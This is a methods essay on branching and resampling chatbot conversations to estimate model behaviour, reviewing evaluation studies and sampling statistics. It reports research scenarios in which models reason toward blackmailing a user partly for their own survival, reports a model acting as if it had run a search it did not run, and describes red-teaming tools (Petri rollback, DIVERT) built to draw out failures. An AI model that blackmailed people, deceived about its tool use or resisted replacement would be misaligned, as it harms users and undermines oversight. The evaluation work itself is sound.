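The method draws heavily on research into the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) treat this reasoning as one of many possible versions and branch it after each sentence. They used a test scenario in which a model can blackmail a man named Kyle by threatening to reveal his affair. They took 20 pieces of reasoning from each of four models, all of which led to blackmail, and drew 100 continuations for every sentence.

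The researchers found that removing a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may express the same idea a few sentences later. They therefore kept resampling until the idea stopped returning, and counted the rounds this took. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, that would mean a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that set out the plan were harder to remove and affected the outcome more. When the researchers let ideas return, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important.

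The same thing can happen in a conversation. If a new second reply leaves out the car ban, the model may propose it in the third, and V will barely change even if the proposal matters a lot. Keeping only the branches in which the idea never returns avoids this, but the model may also have become more cautious in those branches, so the comparison no longer isolates the idea's effect.

A path may have no decisive point, as another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows. They gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, favouring a wrong answer. For each question, they picked reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, placed longer and longer portions of that reasoning after the question, and drew 100 answers for each portion. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually. A conversation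 whose values run 0.30, 0.44, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.85 rises as far as the one in the example, but the rise is spread almost evenly across its replies.

A study can also use very few draws per point if it has many paths. To study how a model judged job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions within each group. Sentences that called a candidate overqualified, for example, made a "no" more likely. This design shows how a type of sentence tends to affect the decision, but a single draw gives almost no information about the effect of any particular sentence.

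### Resampling or editing

To test what would have happened if the model had expressed doubt at some point, an investigator can write the doubtful reply by hand or resample until the model produces one.

Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail or the exposure of private information. Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models and sentences the same model had written in other contexts mostly had effects near zero. Sentences the model produced at the point of insertion had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. They also affected the text that came next more often. In the blackmail scenario, that text showed no effect in 11% of cases, compared with 25% for handwritten sentences.

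The researchers suggest that models ignore or correct text that doesn't fit, but this may be only part of the explanation. The researchers chose the model's own sentences for their similarity to a target meaning, so a sentence that expressed doubt could also have included the start of a different plan. The model changed plans immediately after the insertion about equally often with handwritten sentences (65%) and its own (67%).

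Resampling may also fail to produce the kind of reply a researcher wants to study. If only one reply in 200 expresses doubt, 50 draws have a 22% chance of including at least one that does. A researcher can always edit a reply instead, and can use the same text in every conversation, which makes comparisons easier. Resampling is better for claims about what the model would have done on its own, while editing is better for claims about how a particular text in the history affects what follows.

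### Editing one reply at a time

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* edited conversations to look for the replies that make them fail. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, all at temperature 0. When the user gave an instruction in pieces, replacing all the earlier replies raised scores slightly on average, but the effect varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks. DeepSeek's average score fell by 0.149.

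The researchers then edited single replies in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In each, the model had done well when given the whole instruction at once but had failed, or scored at least 0.10 lower, when given it in pieces. They replaced one reply with "Acknowledged", resent the recorded user messages and let the model generate all its later replies again. They did this for each reply before the last, which gave 1,440 usable edits, or about six per conversation.

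At least one edit improved the score in 151 of the 237 conversations, or 63.7%. On tasks scored pass or fail, at least one edit turned failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations, or 48.4%. On average across conversations, 31.5% of edits raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it. The mean gain was 0.148.

These figures overstate the effect of the edits if the conversations would sometimes have gone better without any edit. The researchers had selected failures, some of which were probably bad luck, and each conversation had about six chances to improve. If a plain rerun succeeds with probability *r*, and the reruns are independent, the chance of at least one success in six is

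1 − (1 − r)⁶

This reaches 48.4% when *r* is only about 0.10. For it to reach 63.7%, *r* would have to be about 0.16. The average *r* would have to be higher if the luck were concentrated in a few borderline conversations.

The paper compares every edited run with the original recorded score. It doesn't report the obvious control, which is to replay each conversation without an edit. This control is needed even at temperature 0, because repeated runs can still differ. When the researchers ran 60 of the edits with the largest effects two more times, only 43 (71.7%) gave the same kind of result (better, unchanged or worse) all three times. Any two runs of the same edit agreed 81.1% of the time. We don't know how often the results of unedited conversations would have changed on replay, but a rate of 10% would be unsurprising and could account for much of the mean gain.

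Two other findings are ambiguous. In about two-thirds of the conversations that improved, several different edits helped, and an edit's distance from the end made almost no difference to its effect. Harmful replies may be spread throughout a conversation, as the paper suggests, but a conversation that often succeeds when rerun would produce the same pattern no matter which reply the researchers edited.

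The experiment that replaced all the replies is less vulnerable to this problem because it included successes as well as failures. On the pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some changes in both directions would occur by chance, so the appropriate measure is the net gain of 108 successes in 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points.

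For a stronger test of single edits, an investigator would replay every conversation several times without an edit and the same number of times with each edit. The investigator would use half of the runs to pick the most influential reply and the other half to measure its effect.

### Replaying the user or simulating a new response

Once a reply has changed, the recorded user messages that follow it may no longer fit. For example, "I prefer the second option" makes no sense if the new reply contains no options. Replaying the recorded messages still ensures that any difference comes from the model's side of the conversation. A user simulator can respond to the new reply, so it captures effects that pass through the user, but it also adds its own variation and tendencies.

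In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations to test what happens after a chatbot responds badly to a vulnerable user. A model played users with conditions such as depression, mania or psychosis in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. The researchers branched a conversation at the first reply that scored at least 7. They branched 518 conversations according to their methods section, but 482 according to a figure caption.

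In one experiment, researchers rewrote the user's message just before the concerning reply so that it put less pressure on the chatbot. They then generated a new reply to the rewritten message and another to the original. The new reply to the original message is a control that the single-edit study lacked, and it is needed because a reply chosen for its high score will tend to score lower on a second draw even if nothing has changed. We calculate from the reported test statistic that the rewritten message lowered the score by an average of about 1.7 standard deviations of the paired differences. Much of this drop is unsurprising, since a milder message tends to get a milder reply.

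In the other experiment, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and had the simulated user write a new response in both branches. The chatbot's next reply was about 0.4 standard deviations less concerning. Over five further replies, the estimated difference was a modest 0.41 points on the 10-point scale, with no clear sign of fading.

That effect could be larger or smaller with real users. The simulated user was told to try to elicit a safety failure, so it may have kept pushing where a real person would have calmed down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the safer replies, and some of the chatbots might never have written anything similar. The researchers also ran each version of a branch only once, which is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of conversations but not to identify the turning point in any one of them.

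Running both a replay and a simulation can show whether a changed reply affects the ending through the user's responses. If the change alters the ending only in the simulation, where the user responds anew, the effect probably depends on those responses. If it alters the ending equally in both, the model's own text is probably enough to produce the effect.

### Asking a question on a side branch

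An investigator may want to know what the model would say about the car ban after each turn, even though the user asks only at the end. The investigator can copy the history to a side branch after each turn, ask the question there and record the answer. The original conversation then continues without the question or the answer, so neither affects later turns.

These answers measure μ at each point, and they need not satisfy the averaging rule for V. A model might recommend the ban 30% of the time if asked after one turn and 60% of the time if asked after two, regardless of its first reply, because the two tests involve different histories.

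*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) used side branches to study models' reports of their own states. Eight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each had 100 conversations of ten turns. After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, and kept the question and answer out of the later turns. They also measured each state with a probe, which computes a score from the model's activations.

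Asking the rating question shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its score after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as far, so the effect doesn't depend on asking about feelings. The score after the rating question had a correlation of only 0.12 with the score after the user's real next message, while scores at the start of consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50.

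The ratings were also more closely related to the probe's score after the question than to its score during the previous reply. Asking the question in a side branch therefore keeps it out of the main conversation, but the question can still affect what is being measured. The answer is good evidence of how the model responds to that question after that history, but weaker evidence of the model's state while it wrote its previous reply. When the outcome can be scored from ordinary replies, as with advice to a distressed user, scoring those is better than asking an extra question.

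Martorell and Bianchi also avoided repeated sampling. Each rating was a single digit, so they read the probabilities of all ten digits directly and used them to compute the average rating. This works only when the answer fits in one token and the investigator can see the probabilities.

### One new reply in each of many conversations

OpenAI uses a much shorter branch, only one reply long, to predict how a new model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations.

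With one draw from each history, the method estimates only an average rate. This suits the company, which wants to know how often a problem will occur among all its users. How well the estimate applies to future users depends on where the starting conversations come from.

The method had correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Most predicted rates were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate on average than assuming no change, partly because many rates stayed about the same. The largest error was in predicting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

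To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. A faithful set-up would have produced the same rates as real use. It didn't always do so, and this mismatch caused most of the largest errors. Using conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, contributed less to them. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Anyone who branches conversations can run the same check by regenerating some replies with the original model and comparing them with the recorded ones.

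Tools are a common source of mismatch when resampling a conversation, because a search or a file may no longer return what it did originally. Williams and colleagues had one model simulate the tool results in coding tasks and another try to pick out the real continuation. At first, the second model picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code and other aids, this rose to 49.5%, which is about what random guessing would produce.

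The method stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model or where the conversation would go next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. Those estimates are of average rates, so an investigator who wants to know how a particular conversation ends still has to continue the branches.

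### Searching for failures

Branching can also reduce the computation needed to find failures. In DIVERT, a model reads a finished customer-service conversation and chooses the user message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most. The system then generates three alternative messages with the same purpose and continues the conversation from the one least similar to the original.

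Branches reuse the start of an earlier conversation, so the agent generated 19.6% fewer tokens per conversation on average. When Nakash and colleagues also counted the simulated user and the creation of the branches, the total saving was about 16%.

They also compared ways of spending a budget of 12 conversations per task. The last column is an average over three types of service.

| Method | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
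|---|---|---|
| 12 full conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full conversations and 4 branches, with the usual simulated user | 15.1 | 75 |
| 8 full conversations and 4 branches, with the most different user message | 16.2 | 81 |

Branching with the usual simulated user saved tokens but exposed failures in slightly fewer tasks, probably because branches with the same beginning can differ less. Changing the user's message more than made up for this, although the differences in task counts are small.

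DIVERT selects unusual user messages at sensitive points, so its branches are not a fair sample of what users would write. Their failure rate therefore doesn't estimate how often the agent fails, and averaging the branches won't give the parent's value.

Petri has a similar feature called rollback. Anthropic released the tool in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It is now a collaboration between Meridian Labs and a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. One model, the auditor, plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour from a target model. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation at any time. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the auditor still remembers all of the abandoned branch, but the target does not remember any of it.

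In one of Petri's built-in scenarios, the auditor plays someone at the start of a manic episode who wants support for destructive plans. It is instructed to roll back the conversation "liberally" when the target declines or is lukewarm. If a target goes along with such a plan 20% of the time, there is a 67% chance that it will do so at least once in five independent attempts. A reader who saw only the final branch would get a badly distorted impression of how often the target goes along. Petri's judge model therefore reads all the branches when it scores an audit.

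The attempts are not independent, however, because the auditor learns from each refusal. If the target refuses to help someone empty their savings and drive to Nevada, the auditor might ask for ideas for a spontaneous road trip instead. If the target then helps, the softer wording may have made the difference, or the target might have helped some of the time anyway. Sending each version 50 times from the same saved point would distinguish these explanations. To estimate how often the target misbehaves in ordinary attempts, an investigator can turn rollback off.

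## Choosing which conversation histories to sample

Even with rollback turned off, an audit in which every user is at the start of a manic episode measures only how the model responds to such users. An average over histories can't be interpreted until the investigator specifies the population: which people, using which product, in what period, and at what point in a conversation.

The population also depends on whether one case is a reply or a conversation. Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random from ChatGPT's traffic. This works for estimating a rate per reply, but long conversations are more likely to be sampled than short ones because they contain more messages. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, only 3.7% of conversations have more than ten exchanges (an exchange is a user message and its reply). The average is about 2.5 exchanges, so those conversations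 must contain at least 16% of all exchanges. They would count for much less in a rate per conversation.

Histories can come from four kinds of source:

| Source | What it covers | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of real use | Subjects and wording that people actually chose | Who agreed to share, and which product and period |
| Simulated users | Whole conversations with a model nobody has used yet | The user's manner, patience and requests |
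| Hand-built designs | Chosen features, including rare combinations | How often those features occur |
| Automated search | Rare failures | How often failures occur |

### Logs of real use

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a web page that required no account. In exchange, users accepted a data-sharing agreement and then confirmed a second notice. The first release contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to April 2024.

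Free, anonymous access affects who uses a chatbot and what they ask. *Trust No Bot* (2024) notes that it may attract people with sensitive or disallowed requests, and at least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of WildChat's user messages as toxic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with a random sample of Microsoft Bing Copilot users. Requests to generate text were roughly four to five times as common in WildChat, and simple factual lookups were much less common. A behaviour that occurs mostly in story writing would therefore look far more common in WildChat than in Copilot. WildChat also contained many prompts built from identical templates, which suggests that programs sent them.

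People may also behave differently when they know researchers will read what they write. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by asking 300 people to donate their existing ChatGPT histories, which they could obtain under European data protection law. These conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges, compared with 1.7 in the latest WildChat release. Part of the gap is due to the recruitment rules, which required donors to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use. Conversations from WildChat users who met the same standard averaged 2.6 exchanges.

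The donors were all adults, and only four were 65 or older. WildChat's demographic data includes location but not age. Researchers therefore can't calculate a rate for teenagers from either dataset.

Privacy rules exclude other conversations. Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may choose a temporary chat because of what they are about to discuss, so these exclusions could change the measured rate of the behaviour under study.

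Consent doesn't remove the risk to users, either. WildChat's creators masked personal details automatically, but according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), they had to remove more after other researchers reported details the masking had missed. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) linked chats that seemed to come from the same person at different internet addresses, but did not try to identify anyone. Linked chats can reveal more about a person than any single chat. To address this problem, Tannenbaum published scores and sampling weights for each conversation but kept the text private.

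Old public logs can still be useful. Williams and colleagues had new models write the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in later ChatGPT use. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may work less well for other companies' products.

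### How simulated users differ from people

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones on the same tasks. Real users averaged 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini, told only to act as a human user, averaged 418, and GPT-5.2 with a persona suited to the task averaged 2,102. Simulated users also revealed more about themselves and gave much more positive feedback.

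Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulator in a standard customer-service test with 451 people. On a scale of similarity to human users from 0 to 100, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. Simulators tended to give all their details at the start and to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated users. The people were paid to play customers, so the gap between simulators and real customers could be larger or smaller.

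Asking a simulator to write less doesn't solve the problem. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) studied conversations with search systems, in which simulated messages averaged 37.5 words and real ones 12.8. On turns where real users' searches found nothing relevant, the simulator's searches found something 57% of the time. In conditions where real users found little, the simulator overestimated the quality of the results by 0.136 on a 0-to-1 scale. Telling the simulator to be terse reduced this error only to 0.087, while fine-tuning a small model on real users' messages reduced it to 0.014, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

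Real users also differ from one another, so comparing them with simulated users requires a baseline. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) provided one by matching each WildChat conversation with another person's conversation about a similar goal. They sorted descriptions of user behaviour into clusters and measured how differently two groups were distributed across those clusters. For coding, the difference was 0.028 between groups of real users and 0.246 between real users and the best of 24 simulators. The gaps were larger for writing. A combination of two simulators with different habits came closer to real users than either simulator did alone.

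A simulated user that resembles one population may not resemble another. The model UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat users' messages. In two tests that also drew on WildChat, it came closest to real users on writing (Mehri and colleagues) and did best overall (Liu and colleagues). But in Zhou and colleagues' customer service tasks, it scored only 62.0, well below the best general-purpose models.

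*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for human evaluation. This is compatible with the other findings if the aim is to compare assistants, because a simulator that inflates every assistant's success rate by ten points still ranks them correctly. An investigator who wants the rate itself needs to check the simulator against real conversations from the population being studied.

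### Hand-built histories and automated search

A hand-built design lets the researcher vary one feature while holding the others fixed. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations backwards from problems with known answers. The final request always matched the original problem, so the answer key still applied. In the earlier turns, the user revealed details gradually, changed a detail or switched from another task. With two changes of each kind, GPT 5.5's accuracy on math problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%.

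This shows that such histories can do harm, but not how often real users produce them. An experiment's rules can also create large effects. In the same study, GPT 5.1's score on software engineering tasks fell from 72% to 0%, apparently because it kept reaching the limit of 100 tool calls per turn.

To study a view such as support for the car ban, a researcher might cross four subjects with three tones and three lengths, each with or without an assigned role, which gives 72 kinds of history. A plain average over them would give a furious user who has assigned the model a role and written for hours the same weight as a calm user with a quick question. Using the design to compare tones is safer, but if tone matters more in long conversations, its average effect also depends on how common long conversations are.

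Automated search goes further by deliberately looking for unusual histories. In airline tasks, Nakash and colleagues found failures on 40 tasks when they ran six full conversations per task, and on 43 when they ran two full conversations and four branches per task. The search found more kinds of failure with the same number of conversations, but because it selects unusual histories, its failure rate doesn't estimate how often failures occur in ordinary conversations.

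Failures saved for later tests are still not a fair sample. OpenAI keeps sets of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues used scores on these prompts to predict whether a type of disallowed content would become more or less common. In cases where the real rate changed substantially, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 92% when they used ordinary conversations. An investigator can best use a failure found by search by describing the kind of conversation that produced it, then checking the logs to see how common that kind is.

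### Who wrote the model's turns

Every history longer than one message contains replies that the model being tested may not have written. In a log, they usually come from another model or an older version of the same model. In a hand-built history, the experimenter may have written or edited them.

To control for differences in conversation history, *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) gave every model the same earlier replies, written by a version of GPT-4, in conversations with up to eight user messages. When a weaker model wrote the earlier replies, the scores changed but the ranking of models usually didn't.

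The scores matter, though, when the claim is about one model's behaviour. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* found that removing the earlier replies lowered quality modestly when those replies came from the logs, but often made little difference when the tested model had written them. Testing only with the logged replies would have overstated how much a model gains from seeing its own.

A model may also treat a borrowed reply differently from its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found questions on which a model consistently preferred one option, such as indie games over blockbusters. They then inserted an earlier reply that argued for the other option and asked for a final answer. In 28% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference even though, when asked, it identified the inserted reply as its own. An experiment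 with borrowed replies could therefore underestimate how strongly a model sticks to what it has actually said. This result doesn't prove that the model recognized the insertion at some level, because a strong preference alone might have the same effect.

Formatting can also reveal that a message was inserted. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the software that reloaded GPT-5.2's messages added hidden tags. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed how often models said the messages were their own. Investigators should therefore inspect the exact text sent to the model, which can differ from what appears on screen.

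To check whether a model would plausibly have written a borrowed reply, an investigator can compute the average log-probability that the model gives its tokens:

s(y | h) = (1/n) × Σ ln p(yᵢ | h, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here *y* is the borrowed reply, *n* is its number of tokens and *h* is the history before it. The score means little by itself, since any particular long reply is improbable. The investigator should draw perhaps 100 replies from the model at the same point and score them the same way. If those scores run from −0.9 to −0.4 and the borrowed reply scores −1.7, the model would rarely write anything like it. A score well above the range is also a warning sign, because text written at a low temperature can be more predictable than the model's ordinary replies. The investigator should check each borrowed reply in the history separately.

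This score depends on both wording and content, so another model's reply may score badly because of its style even if it makes the same recommendation the tested model would. A second check is to count how many of the 100 replies make that recommendation. This also works for commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

Weighting borrowed histories by their probability under the tested model is rarely an effective correction. If one history's replies are 2% less probable per token than another's, their probabilities differ by a factor of about 600 million over 1,000 tokens, so one or two histories would receive nearly all the weight. Having the model write its own replies, or discarding the histories that fail the checks, usually works better.

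Borrowed histories remain appropriate for studying situations where a model continues from another model's replies, as when a service replaces its model partway through a user's conversation. An inserted reply is also suitable for measuring the effect of a particular text, or for showing that a model can behave in a certain way. Histories from a close predecessor may be good enough for estimating how often a behavior occurs, as they mostly were when Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2's conversations to test GPT-5.4.

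### Conversations that reach turn 50

People stop talking to a chatbot because they have what they need, are annoyed, or have something else to do. Conversations that reach turn 50 are therefore not a random sample of all conversations.

In an invented example, 90% of conversations are about practical tasks and 10% are for companionship. After each exchange, a practical conversation continues with probability 0.8 and a companionship conversation with probability 0.95. The model gives a worrying reply 0.1% of the time in practical conversations and 2% of the time in companionship conversations, regardless of their length. The overall rate of worrying replies is 0.29% at the first reply. By turn 50, the 25th reply, 87% of the remaining conversations are for companionship, and the overall rate is 1.76%. This sixfold rise comes entirely from the change in the mix of conversations, since the model's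 behaviour within each kind stays the same.

Selection can also hide a decline in reply quality. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* found WildChat users who abandoned a conversation and started a new one. If people leave when the replies get worse, the long conversations will be the ones that went well.

A fairer test uses the same conversations at both lengths. The investigator takes conversations that reached turn 50, cuts a copy of each at turn 10, and asks the same self-contained question at the end of both versions. Any difference in the replies can't come from comparing different users, but the result applies only to the kind of conversation that reaches turn 50.

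Simulated users don't remove the problem, because someone has to decide when they stop. Liu and colleagues required at least four user messages in each conversation and allowed at most ten. Even UserLM-8b, trained on real messages, was poor at matching when people stop. Forcing every simulated conversation to turn 50 shows what would happen if nobody left, but the people who actually stay that long are a different population.

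### Text that the transcript leaves out

Even logs that contain every visible message often lack the system prompt, which companies change without changing the model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may partly explain this. Williams and colleagues suggest that the most recent conversations may give the best predictions.

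Stored memory is harder to sample. WildChat's service had no accounts, so its conversations presumably contain no notes from earlier chats. A new account has none either. If the claim covers people who use memory, the sample needs to include histories with such notes, in the form the product inserts them. A user whose notes record months of discussion about one political cause may get different answers from a user with two notes about recipes.

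Products also shorten long conversations. Coding tools such as Claude Code summarize early turns when the history approaches its maximum length, so the model may receive a summary of text that the user can still scroll back to read. Tannenbaum found that almost a third of the answers generated from summaries differed materially from those generated from the full conversation, yet they satisfied the request about equally well on average (3.78 out of 4, against 3.80). Tannenbaum therefore recommends that a test shorten conversations the same way the product does.

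### Strata and weights

Once the investigator has named a population, dividing it into strata, or groups of similar histories, can make rare behaviour much easier to measure. Suppose a chatbot's use divides as follows:

| Kind of conversation | Share of use | Rate of the behaviour | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09 points |
| Personal advice | 9% | 2% | 0.18 points |
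| Discussion of a user's delusion | 1% | 30% | 0.30 points |

If Wₛ is a stratum's share and rₛ its rate, the overall rate is

r = Σ Wₛ × rₛ

which comes to 0.57%. More than half of it comes from 1% of the conversations. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain only about 30 of them, and the estimate would have a standard error of 0.14 percentage points.

The investigator can instead sample 1,870 practical conversations, 830 about personal advice and 300 about delusions, then combine the three rates using the true shares. The standard error falls to 0.08 points, which a random sample would need about 8,200 conversations to match. The three sample sizes are proportional to Wₛ × √(rₛ(1 − rₛ)), where Wₛ is a stratum's true share and rₛ is its rate. This allocation is the best one when every conversation takes the same effort to study. The rates aren't known in advance, but a small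 pilot can estimate them roughly. Even 1,000 conversations from each stratum would give a standard error of 0.10 points.

The weights are needed because an unweighted average of 1,000 conversations from each stratum would be 10.7%, almost 19 times the true rate. Leaving out weights also raised the estimate in Tannenbaum's study, though by less. The study drew 90 conversations from a commercial collection and 90 from a public one called PRISM, although PRISM had supplied 72% of the eligible conversations. Removing the earlier turns changed the answer materially in 68.5% of the commercial cases and 35.4% of the PRISM cases, after weighting within each source. The overall figure was 53.3% without weights and 44.7% with them.

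Strata should depend only on what is known before the reply, such as the conversation's subject, its length or whether memory is on. Sorting conversations by how the model responded would make the groups depend on the result being studied. Williams and colleagues note that a uniform sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, and they suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it. This helps only if the failure occurs in a group the investigator chose to oversample.

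Logs are the natural source for the shares, while simulated or hand-built conversations can fill a stratum for which the logs contain too few examples. Errors in the shares matter as much as errors in the rates. If discussions of delusions made up 2% of use instead of 1%, with practical tasks at 89%, the overall rate would be 0.87%. Sampling more replies wouldn't reveal this mistake, so a report should give each stratum's rate and share separately so that readers with better figures for the shares can recalculate the total.

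## How many conversations are needed

Suppose an investigator has chosen a population of histories and can sample 200 replies. They could draw all 200 after a single history, one after each of 200 histories, or something in between. These designs all produce 200 scores, but some give much more precise estimates than others.

### Histories and replies

Let H be the number of histories drawn at random from the population, and K the number of replies to each. (If the population is divided into strata, the formulas below apply within each stratum, and the weights combine the results.) The scores vary for two reasons:

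- The between-history variance, σ_b², is the variance of the average score μ(h) from one history to another.
- The within-history variance, σ_w², is the variance among replies to the same history, averaged over histories. The retest baseline reflects the same variation.

The average of K replies to one history equals μ(h) plus an error with variance σ_w²/K, so across histories it has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/K. Averaging over H independent histories divides this by H:

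Var(mean) = σ_b²/H + σ_w²/(HK)

Drawing more replies per history shrinks only the second term. With one history, the first term stays at σ_b² even after a million replies.

The intraclass correlation, r = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²), is the share of the variance that comes from differences between histories. For a yes-or-no score, it is 0 if every history gives the same chance of a yes, and 1 if the history fully determines the answer. In the invented car-ban data, the model recommended the ban in 90% of conversations about pollution and 20% of those about shops, so the subject alone makes r about 0.5.

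If σ² is the total variance, the formula becomes

Var(mean) = σ²/(HK) × [1 + (K − 1)r]

The expression in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of replies by it gives the number of independent replies that would be equally precise. With 200 replies and an r of 0.4, the results are:

| Histories | Replies to each | Design effect | Equivalent independent replies | Standard error for a rate of 50% |
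|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 80.6 | 2.5 | 32 points |
| 20 | 10 | 4.6 | 43 | 7.6 points |
| 50 | 4 | 2.2 | 91 | 5.2 points |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |

An investigator who drew every reply after one history and ignored the design effect would report a standard error of 3.5 points or less, when the correct figure is 32. Replies from one history never give more precision than 1/r independent replies, however many are drawn. The same limit applies to answers within a conversation that follows Pólya's urn, where any two answers have a correlation of 1/3. A thousand of those answers give about as much precision as three independent ones.

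This applies to claims about an average over a population. If the claim is only about the history in the transcript, all 200 replies should come from that history, and the first term disappears.

For a causal claim, the investigator can use each history twice, with and without the feature in question, and draw K replies to each version. The estimated effect then has variance

Var(effect) = τ²/H + 2σ_w²/(HK)

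where τ² is the variance of the effect from one history to another. Anything about a history that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out. If the feature has the same effect everywhere, τ² is 0, and extra replies are as useful as extra histories.

### When new histories are expensive

A new history may require a long simulated conversation, while a further reply to it requires only one more draw. If a history costs c_h and each reply costs c_k, the total cost is H × (c_h + K × c_k). Minimizing the variance for a fixed total cost gives

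best K = √[(c_h / c_k) × (1 − r) / r]

With an r of 0.4 and histories that cost ten times as much as replies, the best number of replies per history, K, is √15, or about 4. A budget that would pay for 1,400 replies alone then covers 100 histories with four replies each, which is equivalent to 182 independent replies. On the same budget, two or eight replies per history would lower that equivalent number by about 10%, and 20 would lower it by 40%. When histories come from existing logs and cost little, the best K is close to 1.

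*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues for testing agents on more questions instead of repeating the same ones. If the variance between questions is five times the variance between attempts at the same question, 100 questions with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 attempts each.

Their formula for confidence intervals, however, treats every attempt as independent. Most of their tests used 64 attempts per question, and they found intraclass correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula's standard error would be too small by a factor of 5.7 for generalizing to similar questions.

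### Estimating r from a pilot

A pilot needs at least two replies to each history, because the investigator can't separate the two variances with only one. The investigator computes the variance of the replies within each history and averages these variances to estimate σ_w². To estimate σ_b², the investigator computes the variance of the history averages and subtracts σ_w²/K, because those averages still contain some random variation from the replies.

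Suppose a pilot has 40 histories with five replies each. The average variance within a history is 0.15, and the variance of the 40 averages is 0.13. Then σ_b² = 0.13 − 0.15/5 = 0.10, and r = 0.10/(0.10 + 0.15) = 0.4. Skipping the subtraction, as Mustahsan and colleagues do in their formula, would give r = 0.46. The error is small with 64 attempts per question but large with two or three.

This pilot's estimate of r has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so r could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.55. The choice of K isn't very sensitive to r. At a cost ratio of ten, the best K is 5.5 if r is 0.25 and 2.9 if r is 0.55.

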